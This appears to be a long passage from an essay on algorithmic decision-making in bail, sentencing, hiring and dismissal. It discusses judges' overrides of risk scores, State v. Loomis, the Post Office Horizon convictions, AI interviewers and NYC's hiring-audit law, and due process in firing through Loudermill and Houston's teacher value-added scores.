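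Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges knew something that the score left out. They compared each judge's results with what the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, judges who overrode the tool raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones.

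The other 10 per cent did better than the tool. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release. A court that banned overrides would prevent the weaker judges' mistakes but also lose the better judges' knowledge. The court would do better to track each judge's overrides and show her the results.

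Judges also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, probably because a judge who follows advice takes less of the blame if the defendant reoffends.

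The newest research mostly confirms that scores change decisions less than people hoped or feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the field and found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In Utah, judges released 18.3 per cent of defendants when they couldn't see the score and 23.6 per cent when they could. The tool favoured release in about two-thirds of cases, but judges set cash bail in 80 per cent of those cases without seeing its advice and in 72 per cent after seeing it.

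A simple rule in Kentucky had a much larger effect than the Utah score. The state began automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. According to *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025), the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The rule covered only minor cases, so its effect can't be compared directly with that of a score that covers everyone. But the rule took the decision away from judges, whereas the Utah score only gave them more information.

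### How much risk justifies jail

The best-known argument about risk scores concerns race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and COMPAS does pass another common test of fairness, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk whatever a person's race.

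A tool can pass that test and still have unequal error rates. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 60 per cent of those the tool labels high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of the rest. If the tool labels 500 people high-risk in the first group and 250 in the second, it wrongly labels as high-risk 200 of the first group's 600 non-reoffenders (33 per cent) and 100 of the second group's 700 (14 per cent).

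Making those rates equal would not settle whether the detention was just. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, the state would still be jailing people to prevent crimes they had not committed, and they might have no way to understand or challenge the prediction. He takes no side on whether such detention is ever legitimate, but he is right that this question is separate from racial disparity. Equal error rates also do not help a defendant whose file wrongly lists an arrest.

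Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to work out how much risk would be enough in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). They argued that detention must prevent more harm than it causes, and that the detainee's suffering counts in full because no court has convicted him. Let *r* be the amount by which detention reduces the chance of a crime, *V* the harm of that crime to its victim, and *J* the harm of jail to the detainee. Detention is then justified only if

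*r* × *V* > *J*

If a court must jail ten people for three months to prevent one robbery, *r* is 10 per cent, so jailing them is justified only if the robbery is more than ten times as bad as three months in jail. Stevenson and Mayson estimated the two harms by asking people whether they would rather suffer a particular crime or spend a particular time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk.

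Survey answers about imaginary crimes are a weak basis for a legal threshold, but the tools' accuracy gives the conclusion some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one person who will reoffend and one who won't, such a tool rates the wrong person as riskier 27 to 36 per cent of the time. In Utah, even among defendants for whom the judge's decision and the tool's unseen recommendation were both against outright release, only 23.1 per cent faced a new arrest or citation within two years. Time in jail may have lowered that figure, but the figure also includes offences far less serious than robbery.

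Risk scores also measure the wrong quantity for this test. They estimate how likely a person is to offend if released, while *r* depends on how much detention would change that. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would not offend either way, those who would offend either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would lead to offend, perhaps because they lost a job or a home. Two men with a 30 per cent risk can get the same score even if bail would cut one man's risk to 10 per cent and raise the other's to 40. The researchers propose "triage scores" that account for both outcomes, but they haven't yet built one for courts to use.

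### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on risk scores concerns sentencing. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A corrections officer's report to the judge included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

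In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its formula secret, that the judge had sentenced him on data about a group instead of as an individual, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments, and no justice dissented. It noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his score, such as the entry listing twelve previous arrests. It found that the sentence was still individual because the judge had also considered other evidence. It also found that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The judge had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

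The answer about accuracy is only partly convincing. Loomis could have objected if the report had listed somebody else's arrests as his, but he had no way of knowing how much weight the formula gave arrests, so he could not have argued that it gave them too much.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision outside. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score has to carry these limits and five warnings:

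- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff to use in treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

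A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that these warnings will not work. A judge can't know from them how sceptical to be, because she learns that studies have raised questions but not which studies or how serious the problems are. Most judges can't assess such a tool themselves. One of the Wisconsin justices wrote that her court "needed all the help it could get" to understand COMPAS, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Judges also face pressure to use the tools, and a number can influence people's decisions even when they know it is weak. The comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or holding back until there are more studies. *Algorithmic Injustice*, another critique, also argues that the court failed to protect defendants' rights.

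The facts of the case support these critics. Loomis's report warned that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing anyway, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. A defender of the ruling could answer that judges have always guessed at risk, and that a defendant can at least see a score. The modest effects in later studies also suggest that scores influence judges less than the comment warned.

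Changing the order in which judges work would probably do more than another warning. Sentencing has several purposes, and the court called a risk score a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because the risk of future crime has no bearing on how much punishment a person deserves. A judge could set the length first, write down her reasons, and only then open the risk assessment to choose the conditions of supervision.

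### When courts trust the computer

Courts can do more damage when they treat a computer's output as a record of fact than when they use a risk score, which is openly a prediction. Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed postmasters. The system made it look as if money was missing. *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (Morning Star) reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of postmasters of stealing. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) says the accusations rested on computer evidence known to be flawed. Some postmasters went to prison, others lost their homes, and at least seven people killed themselves.

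These defendants had what the moral judgment model requires, including a charge, a lawyer and a judge. Their trials failed because of a rule about evidence. English law had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. A postmaster could see the shortfall on her screen, but Fujitsu held the technical records that might have explained it.

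Courts that apply the presumption confuse software that is usually right with software that is right in the case before them. If 10,000 branches use the software for 15 years, and a fault creates a false shortfall once in every 1,000 branch-years, the software works 99.9 per cent of the time and still produces 150 false shortfalls. If real thefts are equally common, half the people with a shortfall are innocent, and only they would need to challenge the software.

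Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024, but compensation has been slow. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 about 87 per cent of claims had been settled and the cost had passed £1.7 billion. Postmasters have until the summer of 2027 to apply, and the software that branches used before Horizon is now under investigation. Hyde blames the delays on an adversarial claims process and says that legal costs took up much of some early settlements.

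Holding people responsible has been slow too. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) criticises the benefits department for its slow review of about 100 prosecutions it brought with the Post Office's support. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that the compensation advisory board doubts that legal regulators have enough power to investigate the lawyers involved.

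In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. A better rule would make the side that relies on the software hand over its error logs and list of known faults, and then prove that the software worked on the occasion in question. This would be excessive for a routine printout that nobody disputes, so the duty could begin when a defendant says the record is wrong. She should not have to explain first why it is wrong.

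### AI in drafting and deciding

Judges have also begun to use language models in their own work. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey later said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said that a clerk had used Perplexity, another AI service. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

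Courts have responded mostly with policies on how staff may use AI. Interim guidance for the federal courts from July 2025 advises against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. California adopted a rule that month requiring any state court that allows generative AI to have a policy by mid-December. The policy must protect confidential information and require users to check the output for accuracy. The rule covers judges only when they are doing something other than deciding cases, and California has only an advisory standard for their work on cases.

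A language model will write a fluent argument for whichever result a judge asks for, so she loses the discipline of having to find reasons herself. Checking for invented citations is necessary, but it does not address this subtler risk. A judge who wants help could write down the result and her main reasons first, then use the model to improve the prose or argue the other side.

Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. This is easier to justify than an AI judge, because both sides consent and neither faces prison. Leading models also change some verdicts when given the same case twice, so a defendant's freedom could depend on which run a criminal court used.

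### What needs a hearing

Bureaucratic rationality is the right model for releasing people after arrest. A legislature can publish a rule that releases everyone arrested for certain offences, as Kentucky's programme did, or everyone below a certain risk score. Neither rule requires a hearing, because the person released gets what he would have asked for. The objection is that a later victim of someone released this way had no hearing either. This is a real drawback and a reason to set the threshold publicly and let prosecutors ask for a hearing in particular cases, but it does not justify holding everyone else until a judge has time for them.

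Professional treatment fits decisions about supervision, drug treatment and help with getting to court. COMPAS was designed for this kind of work. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the better judges were much more likely than the weaker ones to order treatment or counselling. A probation officer can use a score more safely here because she can change the plan if the score was wrong.

Moral judgment should govern detention before trial, the verdict and the length of a sentence. A risk score may give a court a reason to hold a detention hearing, but the judge should not detain anyone on the score alone. At the hearing, the defendant should see every fact used to calculate the score and the table used to convert it into a recommendation. He should also have a lawyer who can argue that a text message reminder or a weekly visit would be enough instead of detention. The score should play no part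 in deciding how long a sentence he deserves. If a computer record is the only evidence that money is missing, a postmaster accused of stealing it should get the error logs before she has to plead.

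## Hiring decisions

Mashaw's standard applies to hiring only by analogy, because no statute settles who deserves a job. Employers write their own criteria, whereas a bail judge applies a law that specifies what she may consider. Rejected applicants also usually get a short email or nothing, while the person a bail judge jails will eventually get a hearing. Employers therefore need another justification for their criteria, and the best available one is evidence that the criteria pick out people who will do the job well.

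Scarcity also changes what counts as a mistake. If 200 of the applicants for 100 posts would do the job well, even a perfect method must reject 100 of them. A good applicant who loses to another can't say that the employer owed her the job. She has a stronger complaint if the employer got her record wrong, used a criterion unrelated to the work or discriminated unlawfully. She will rarely find out if any of these happened, because employers seldom give reasons and she never sees the other applications.

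### Validity and bias

A selection test is valid to the extent that it predicts job performance. In the example, choosing 100 people by lottery would produce about 20 good workers. A test that selects 100 people, 40 of whom do well, doubles that number. But the employer sees only that 40 did well and 60 didn't. It doesn't know that just 160 of the 900 people it rejected would have done well, so it can't tell whether the test helped. Courts likewise can't observe how the defendants they keep in jail would have behaved if released. To find out whether the test helps, the employer would have to hire some people regardless of their scores and compare them with those hired on the test. It would need about 80 hires in each group to distinguish 40 per cent from 20 per cent by the usual statistical standards.

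A bias audit measures how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. Its main statistic is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse effect, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule".

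A screener that passes 100 of 1,000 applicants at random selects no better than a lottery, but it should satisfy an audit based on enough applicants because it will pass every group at about the same rate. It could still fail an audit of a single round. With 500 men and 500 women, chance alone would push one sex's pass rate below 0.8 times the other's about a quarter of the time, though this would almost never happen with ten times as many applicants. A valid test can also fail if one group has had fewer chances to learn a skill the job requires.

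American law has connected the two questions through disparate impact, a doctrine that holds employers liable for discriminatory outcomes they did not intend. An employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Justice Department, in a June 2026 memo, called the federal guidelines on disparate impact inconsistent with civil rights law. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that they would still enforce the doctrine. If the department's view prevails, employers will lose one of their main legal reasons to check whether their tests work.

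### From bookshelves to AI interviewers

Hiring software did badly in early independent tests. In 2021, investigators found that digitally adding a bookshelf to a candidate's video considerably raised the score given by Retorio, a video-analysis tool, as did a pair of glasses. Other products judged personality by how long someone waited before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan, who recounts these examples, wrote in August 2025 that he knew of no vendor that had allowed an independent audit of validity. He also argued that such tools harm people even when they treat every group alike, because it is demeaning to have to work out what a machine will score highly. Employers mostly use these tools to hire for jobs like retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them.

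Recent field experiments are much more favourable to AI. The largest, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work, and 17 per cent more still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

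The last two figures are almost equal, so the additional hires were apparently about as likely to stay as anyone else. The AI seems to have helped recruiters find a larger number of acceptable candidates. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

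Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, tested whether recruiters learn anything from an AI interview that they don't learn from a résumé. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, while others saw only the résumé and a score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed all the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen each one. He passed 46 per cent of those chosen with the report and 29 per cent of the rest. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering job, the gap was 20 percentage points.

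Both estimates are imprecise because few people reached the final round. The 95 per cent range runs from about 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and from about −3 to 43 in the second. Two of the researchers also work for the company that sells the interview. Passing a manager's interview reflects only one person's opinion of how a candidate will perform.

The reports did reveal one kind of false information. About a fifth of those who finished the AI interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill on their résumés but showed no proficiency in it. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown a skill. The interview served a similar purpose to the medical examination that the disability agency bought when a file contained too little information. But here much of the burden falls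 on the applicants. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and three-quarters of the people invited never completed it.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent validity study. The researchers advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Some applicants had a one-way interview, in which they recorded answers to set questions without an interviewer, some had a live online interview, and a control group had neither. The one-way interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 53 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the live one. It put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women more than men.

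Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a job twelve months later and how senior it would be. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer influenced how they judged the rest.

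This result weakens the claim that such tools are no better than random numbers. However, getting a job is different from doing it well. Most of the Fortune 100 also use this tool, and if other employers used it to reject the same low scorers, it would have helped cause the outcome it predicted. Creel and Hellman worried about this kind of sector-wide exclusion.

The study also shows that bias audits can miss applicants who drop out before they are scored. Suppose an employer invites 500 men and 500 women to a one-way interview, 200 men and 175 women complete it, and the software passes two-fifths of each group. An audit of only the people scored would report an impact ratio of 1. But 80 of the 500 men and 70 of the 500 women passed, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.875.

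Evidence on résumé screening is less clear. Avery and colleagues describe research on bias in AI résumé screeners as mixed. They cite a simulation in which algorithms would have picked candidates with more hiring potential than the recruiters' picks. Aka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a machine-learning screener improved on human reviewers and gave more interviews to people with unconventional backgrounds. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that language models' decisions, including on hiring, shifted with traits the models seldom mentioned. Applicants also increasingly use language models to write their résumés, which makes résumés less informative to both people and machines.

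### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. Employers must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they will use the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and race. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

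Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents and found 116 audits, from about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little of its own. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their results were due to chance. Auditors could also pool data from several employers, so a company might publish an audit that contained little or nothing about its own hiring.

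Missing data made the results harder to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* people in a group passed out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men passed, the women's reported impact ratio would be 0.8. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex and all were women, the women's pass rate could be as low as 27 per cent, if none of the 50 passed, or as high as 60 per cent, if all did. Their impact ratio could then be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants resembled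 the known ones, the figure would fall to 28 per cent.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that employers largely decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways.

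The city did not check much either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline to make test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a firm that performs such audits.

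The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. A new commissioner has since taken a tougher approach to enforcement in general, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Mills reports that the agency began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has issued its first fines, but names no company that paid one.

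The law did make public some figures that nobody outside these companies had seen, and researchers could use them to show where the audits fell short. Better enforcement would produce more of these figures, but it would not show whether any of the tools can identify a good employee, because the law doesn't require anyone to test that.

### Who answers for a rejection

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and every one turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. His case, *Mobley v. Workday*, rests on the theory that a vendor shares liability for discrimination when employers use its tools to do part of their hiring. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case.

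Judge Lin let most of an expanded version of the lawsuit against Workday proceed on 22 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs that were also outside it. Lin disagreed, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40.

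These rulings decide which claims may go forward, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false, that its technology evaluates only job qualifications, and that it does not make hiring decisions. Suits like this one are rare even though surveys suggest that over 80 per cent of American employers use AI in hiring. One likely reason is that many applicants never learn that software assessed them.

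Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that this arrangement lets everyone hold somebody else responsible. The vendor says the employer decides, while the employer's reviewer sees a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. She compares this with Air Canada's claim in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which a Canadian tribunal rejected. She concludes that responsibility should stay with the people who designed, configured, bought and benefited from the tool.

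Vendors can reasonably reply that they can't control how each customer uses their software. One employer may interview everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90. It therefore makes sense to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The employer should answer to the applicant for the criteria and cut-off it chooses. The vendor chooses the training data and the model, so it should answer for faults that recur across employers. Rejected applicants should not have to work out whether the employer or the vendor caused the problem before either will respond.

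A second lawsuit concerns the data used to score applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik applied for jobs through software made by Eightfold AI and never got an interview. They sued the company in a California court in January 2026, and the case is now in federal court. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they accuse Eightfold of compiling personal data without proper disclosure or consent, and of predicting how well applicants would fit a job. The software allegedly labeled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications.

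The plaintiffs argue that such a profile is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that covers credit files and background checks. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's argument that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. In October, Mills described the question as still undecided.

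If the plaintiffs win, vendors might have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and investigate disputed information, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Employers might need an applicant's permission before obtaining a score, and might have to send adverse action notices. ZwillGen notes the counter-argument that applicants arguably already control the software's input if they supply most of the data themselves.

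Consumer-report law is best suited to correcting errors of fact. An applicant can prove that she worked somewhere for three years, but it is hard to see how she could prove that she is not an introvert. Even if she could, the employer might have no evidence that introverts do the job badly. A win for the plaintiffs in the consumer-report case would give applicants something close to Mashaw's accurate file. *Mobley* tests whether the vendor is legally responsible for what its software does with the file. Neither case would directly require anyone to show that a score predicts performance.

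### A proportionate burden

Employers have a good case for inexpensive screening. A recruiter who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications needs 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, before she interviews anyone. In practice she will skim, and her attention to an application will depend on where it sits in the pile. Employers also know things about a job that no outsider does, and they bear the cost of a bad hire.

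The case for discretion is weaker when managers use it to overrule a good test. Aka and colleagues cite a study in which managers who overruled a test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected. Discretion over aims is different, because an employer may prefer a patient salesperson to a pushy one without needing a study to justify the preference. The employer should only have to show that its method finds patient people.

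The burden should also depend on how many people the employer screens. A shop that hires three people a year would need more than fifty years to collect two groups of 80 hires, but a vendor with a thousand such customers could pool their results. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| | Employer filling one post | Employer screening thousands | Vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job-related criteria | Write them down before reading applications | Link everything the tool scores to a task in the job | Leave out traits that nobody has linked to the work |
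| Validity evidence | Ask the vendor for its evidence, or set a short sample of the work | Follow up hires, including a few let through regardless of score | Pool results across customers and let outsiders test them |
| Notice | A line in the advertisement | What the tool assesses and how long it takes, before anyone starts | A plain description that employers can pass on |
| Correction of data | Answer messages about factual mistakes | Show applicants the record before scoring it | Correct a false record for every customer |
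| A route to a person | The manager who is hiring | Someone who can return an applicant to the pool | Staff who can trace a fault |

Some of this is already law in places such as Illinois, which has required notice of AI use in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

An employer has to correct mistakes early, because it can't easily give someone a job that it has already filled. It could show applicants the dates and qualifications that the software extracted from their résumés and ask them to confirm these, which would take them a couple of minutes. Checking later objections need not take long either. If 3 per cent of 900 rejected applicants report a mistake and each report takes ten minutes to check, the employer spends four and a half hours.

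The person who handles these reports should correct the facts and have the application scored again, without substituting her own impression of the applicant's talent. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the employer. That improvement has some value, but the study of managers' overrides suggests that such a review can also lead to worse hiring choices.

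The risk that applicants will game published criteria is a good reason for employers to keep the questions and scoring key private, but not to conceal that the job requires spreadsheet skills or that software will assess the answers. If a test stops working once applicants know what it measures, it was probably not measuring a skill they need at work.

An employer with no evidence that its screening tool works could more cheaply check applicants' basic qualifications, draw lots among those who qualify, and interview the winners. Applicants would not have to spend time on balloon games, and those who lost the draw would have a fresh chance with the next employer.

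## Firing decisions

An employer that dismisses a worker takes away an income she already lives on, whereas a rejected applicant loses the chance of one. The worker may have moved house for the job, refused other offers or taken on a mortgage, and the employer usually knew she would rely on the job. If the employer accuses her of misconduct, the next one will probably ask why she left.

Listening to the people affected also takes much less time in firing than in hiring. An employer can hear an employee it plans to dismiss in half an hour, but spending that long with every rejected applicant for a post that drew 300 would take about 150 hours.

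A wrongful rejection can harm someone more than a wrongful dismissal, for example when the applicant has been out of work for two years and the dismissed employee is a well-paid engineer. But a dismissed employee has usually relied on the job, and may also have an accusation to answer.

### Loudermill and the chance to reply

The leading American case began when two Ohio school boards each fired an employee. In 1979 the Cleveland Board of Education hired James Loudermill as a security guard after he wrote on his application that he had no felony conviction. Eleven months later the board discovered his 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without asking him about it. Another board fired Richard Donnelly, a bus mechanic, because he had failed an eye test designed for school bus drivers.

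In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Ohio school board employees who, under state law, could be dismissed only for cause. The Court treated that protection as property, so due process applied. Before dismissing a protected employee, a public employer must state the charge, explain its evidence and let the employee respond in person or in writing. This exchange is only "an initial check against mistaken decisions", and a full hearing can come later.

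Loudermill's case shows why a correct record may not settle an accusation. He had the conviction, but the board had accused him of lying, and he said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour, a less serious crime. The Court found this plausible because he had received a fine and a suspended six-month sentence. A referee who heard him recommended reinstating him, but the city's civil service commission upheld the dismissal. Donnelly did get his job back, but without back pay.

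Justice Marshall thought the Court had required too little. When witnesses disagreed about the facts, he wanted the employee to be able to question them before his wages stopped. Loudermill waited nine months for the commission's decision, and many states refused unemployment benefits to people dismissed for misconduct. Marshall added that an employer that must keep paying has a reason to finish the case quickly. But continued pay also gives a guilty employee a reason to delay.

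### At-will employment and just cause

*Loudermill* protects only public employees whose jobs a statute or contract already protects. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them for any reason or none, and they can leave just as freely. The main exceptions are unlawful reasons, such as race or retaliation for reporting a crime. Montana is the only state that generally requires private employers to have good cause to dismiss someone, and only after a probationary period.

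Most American union contracts require just cause to fire a worker, and many other countries have similar rules. Arbitrators commonly ask whether the worker knew the rule, whether the rule was reasonable, whether the employer investigated fairly before acting, and whether it had proof. They also ask whether the employer treated other workers the same way and whether the punishment fitted the offence. Software can supply evidence on some of these questions, but telling a worker that the system flagged them doesn't answer any of them.

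The arguments for at-will employment are good reasons to let employers dismiss people on many different grounds, but much weaker reasons to let them hide those grounds or refuse to hear a reply. Defenders argue that firms hire more readily when they can easily undo a mistake, which helps applicants with weak records. A café owner also shouldn't need a case file to part with a cook she can't work with. But if she believes he stole from the till, a ten-minute conversation with him might show that the money was miscounted, and she could keep a good cook.

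In a redundancy, the employer accuses nobody of wrongdoing, so accurate records matter more than a hearing. If the employer ranks staff by skills and length of service, each person should be able to see and correct their own entries before the employer makes the final list.

### Secret scores in Houston

In 2011 Houston's public schools licensed EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that scores teachers by estimating how much they contribute to their pupils' progress. According to Courthouse News, it compares the pupils' test results with the statewide average for the same grade or course. From 2011 to 2016 these "value-added" scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations, and the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations (Education Week, 2017). Midpage's case summary, *Houston Federation of Teachers*, adds that the district made low growth in the scores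 a ground for dismissal and set goals for removing teachers whom the program rated ineffective.

In a simplified example, a teacher's pupils average 68 on a test and the program predicted 70, so her score is −2. If the program should have predicted 67, her score should have been +1. She can look up the 68, but she can't find the mistake without knowing how the program calculated the 70.

Houston's teachers received summary reports and lists of the pupils linked to them, but not the formula or the full data for comparison. SAS called the algorithm a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said*. The district told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everybody else's score.

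The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith saw nothing inherently wrong with measuring performance. He rejected the claims that the scores were irrational, were too vague and denied teachers equal treatment, since the Constitution allows governments to use crude tools. But he let the claim about fair procedure go to trial, writing that the system posed "a realistic threat" to the teachers' protected interest in their jobs (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). He added that if a secret formula makes fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to end the policy and let the company keep the formula secret.

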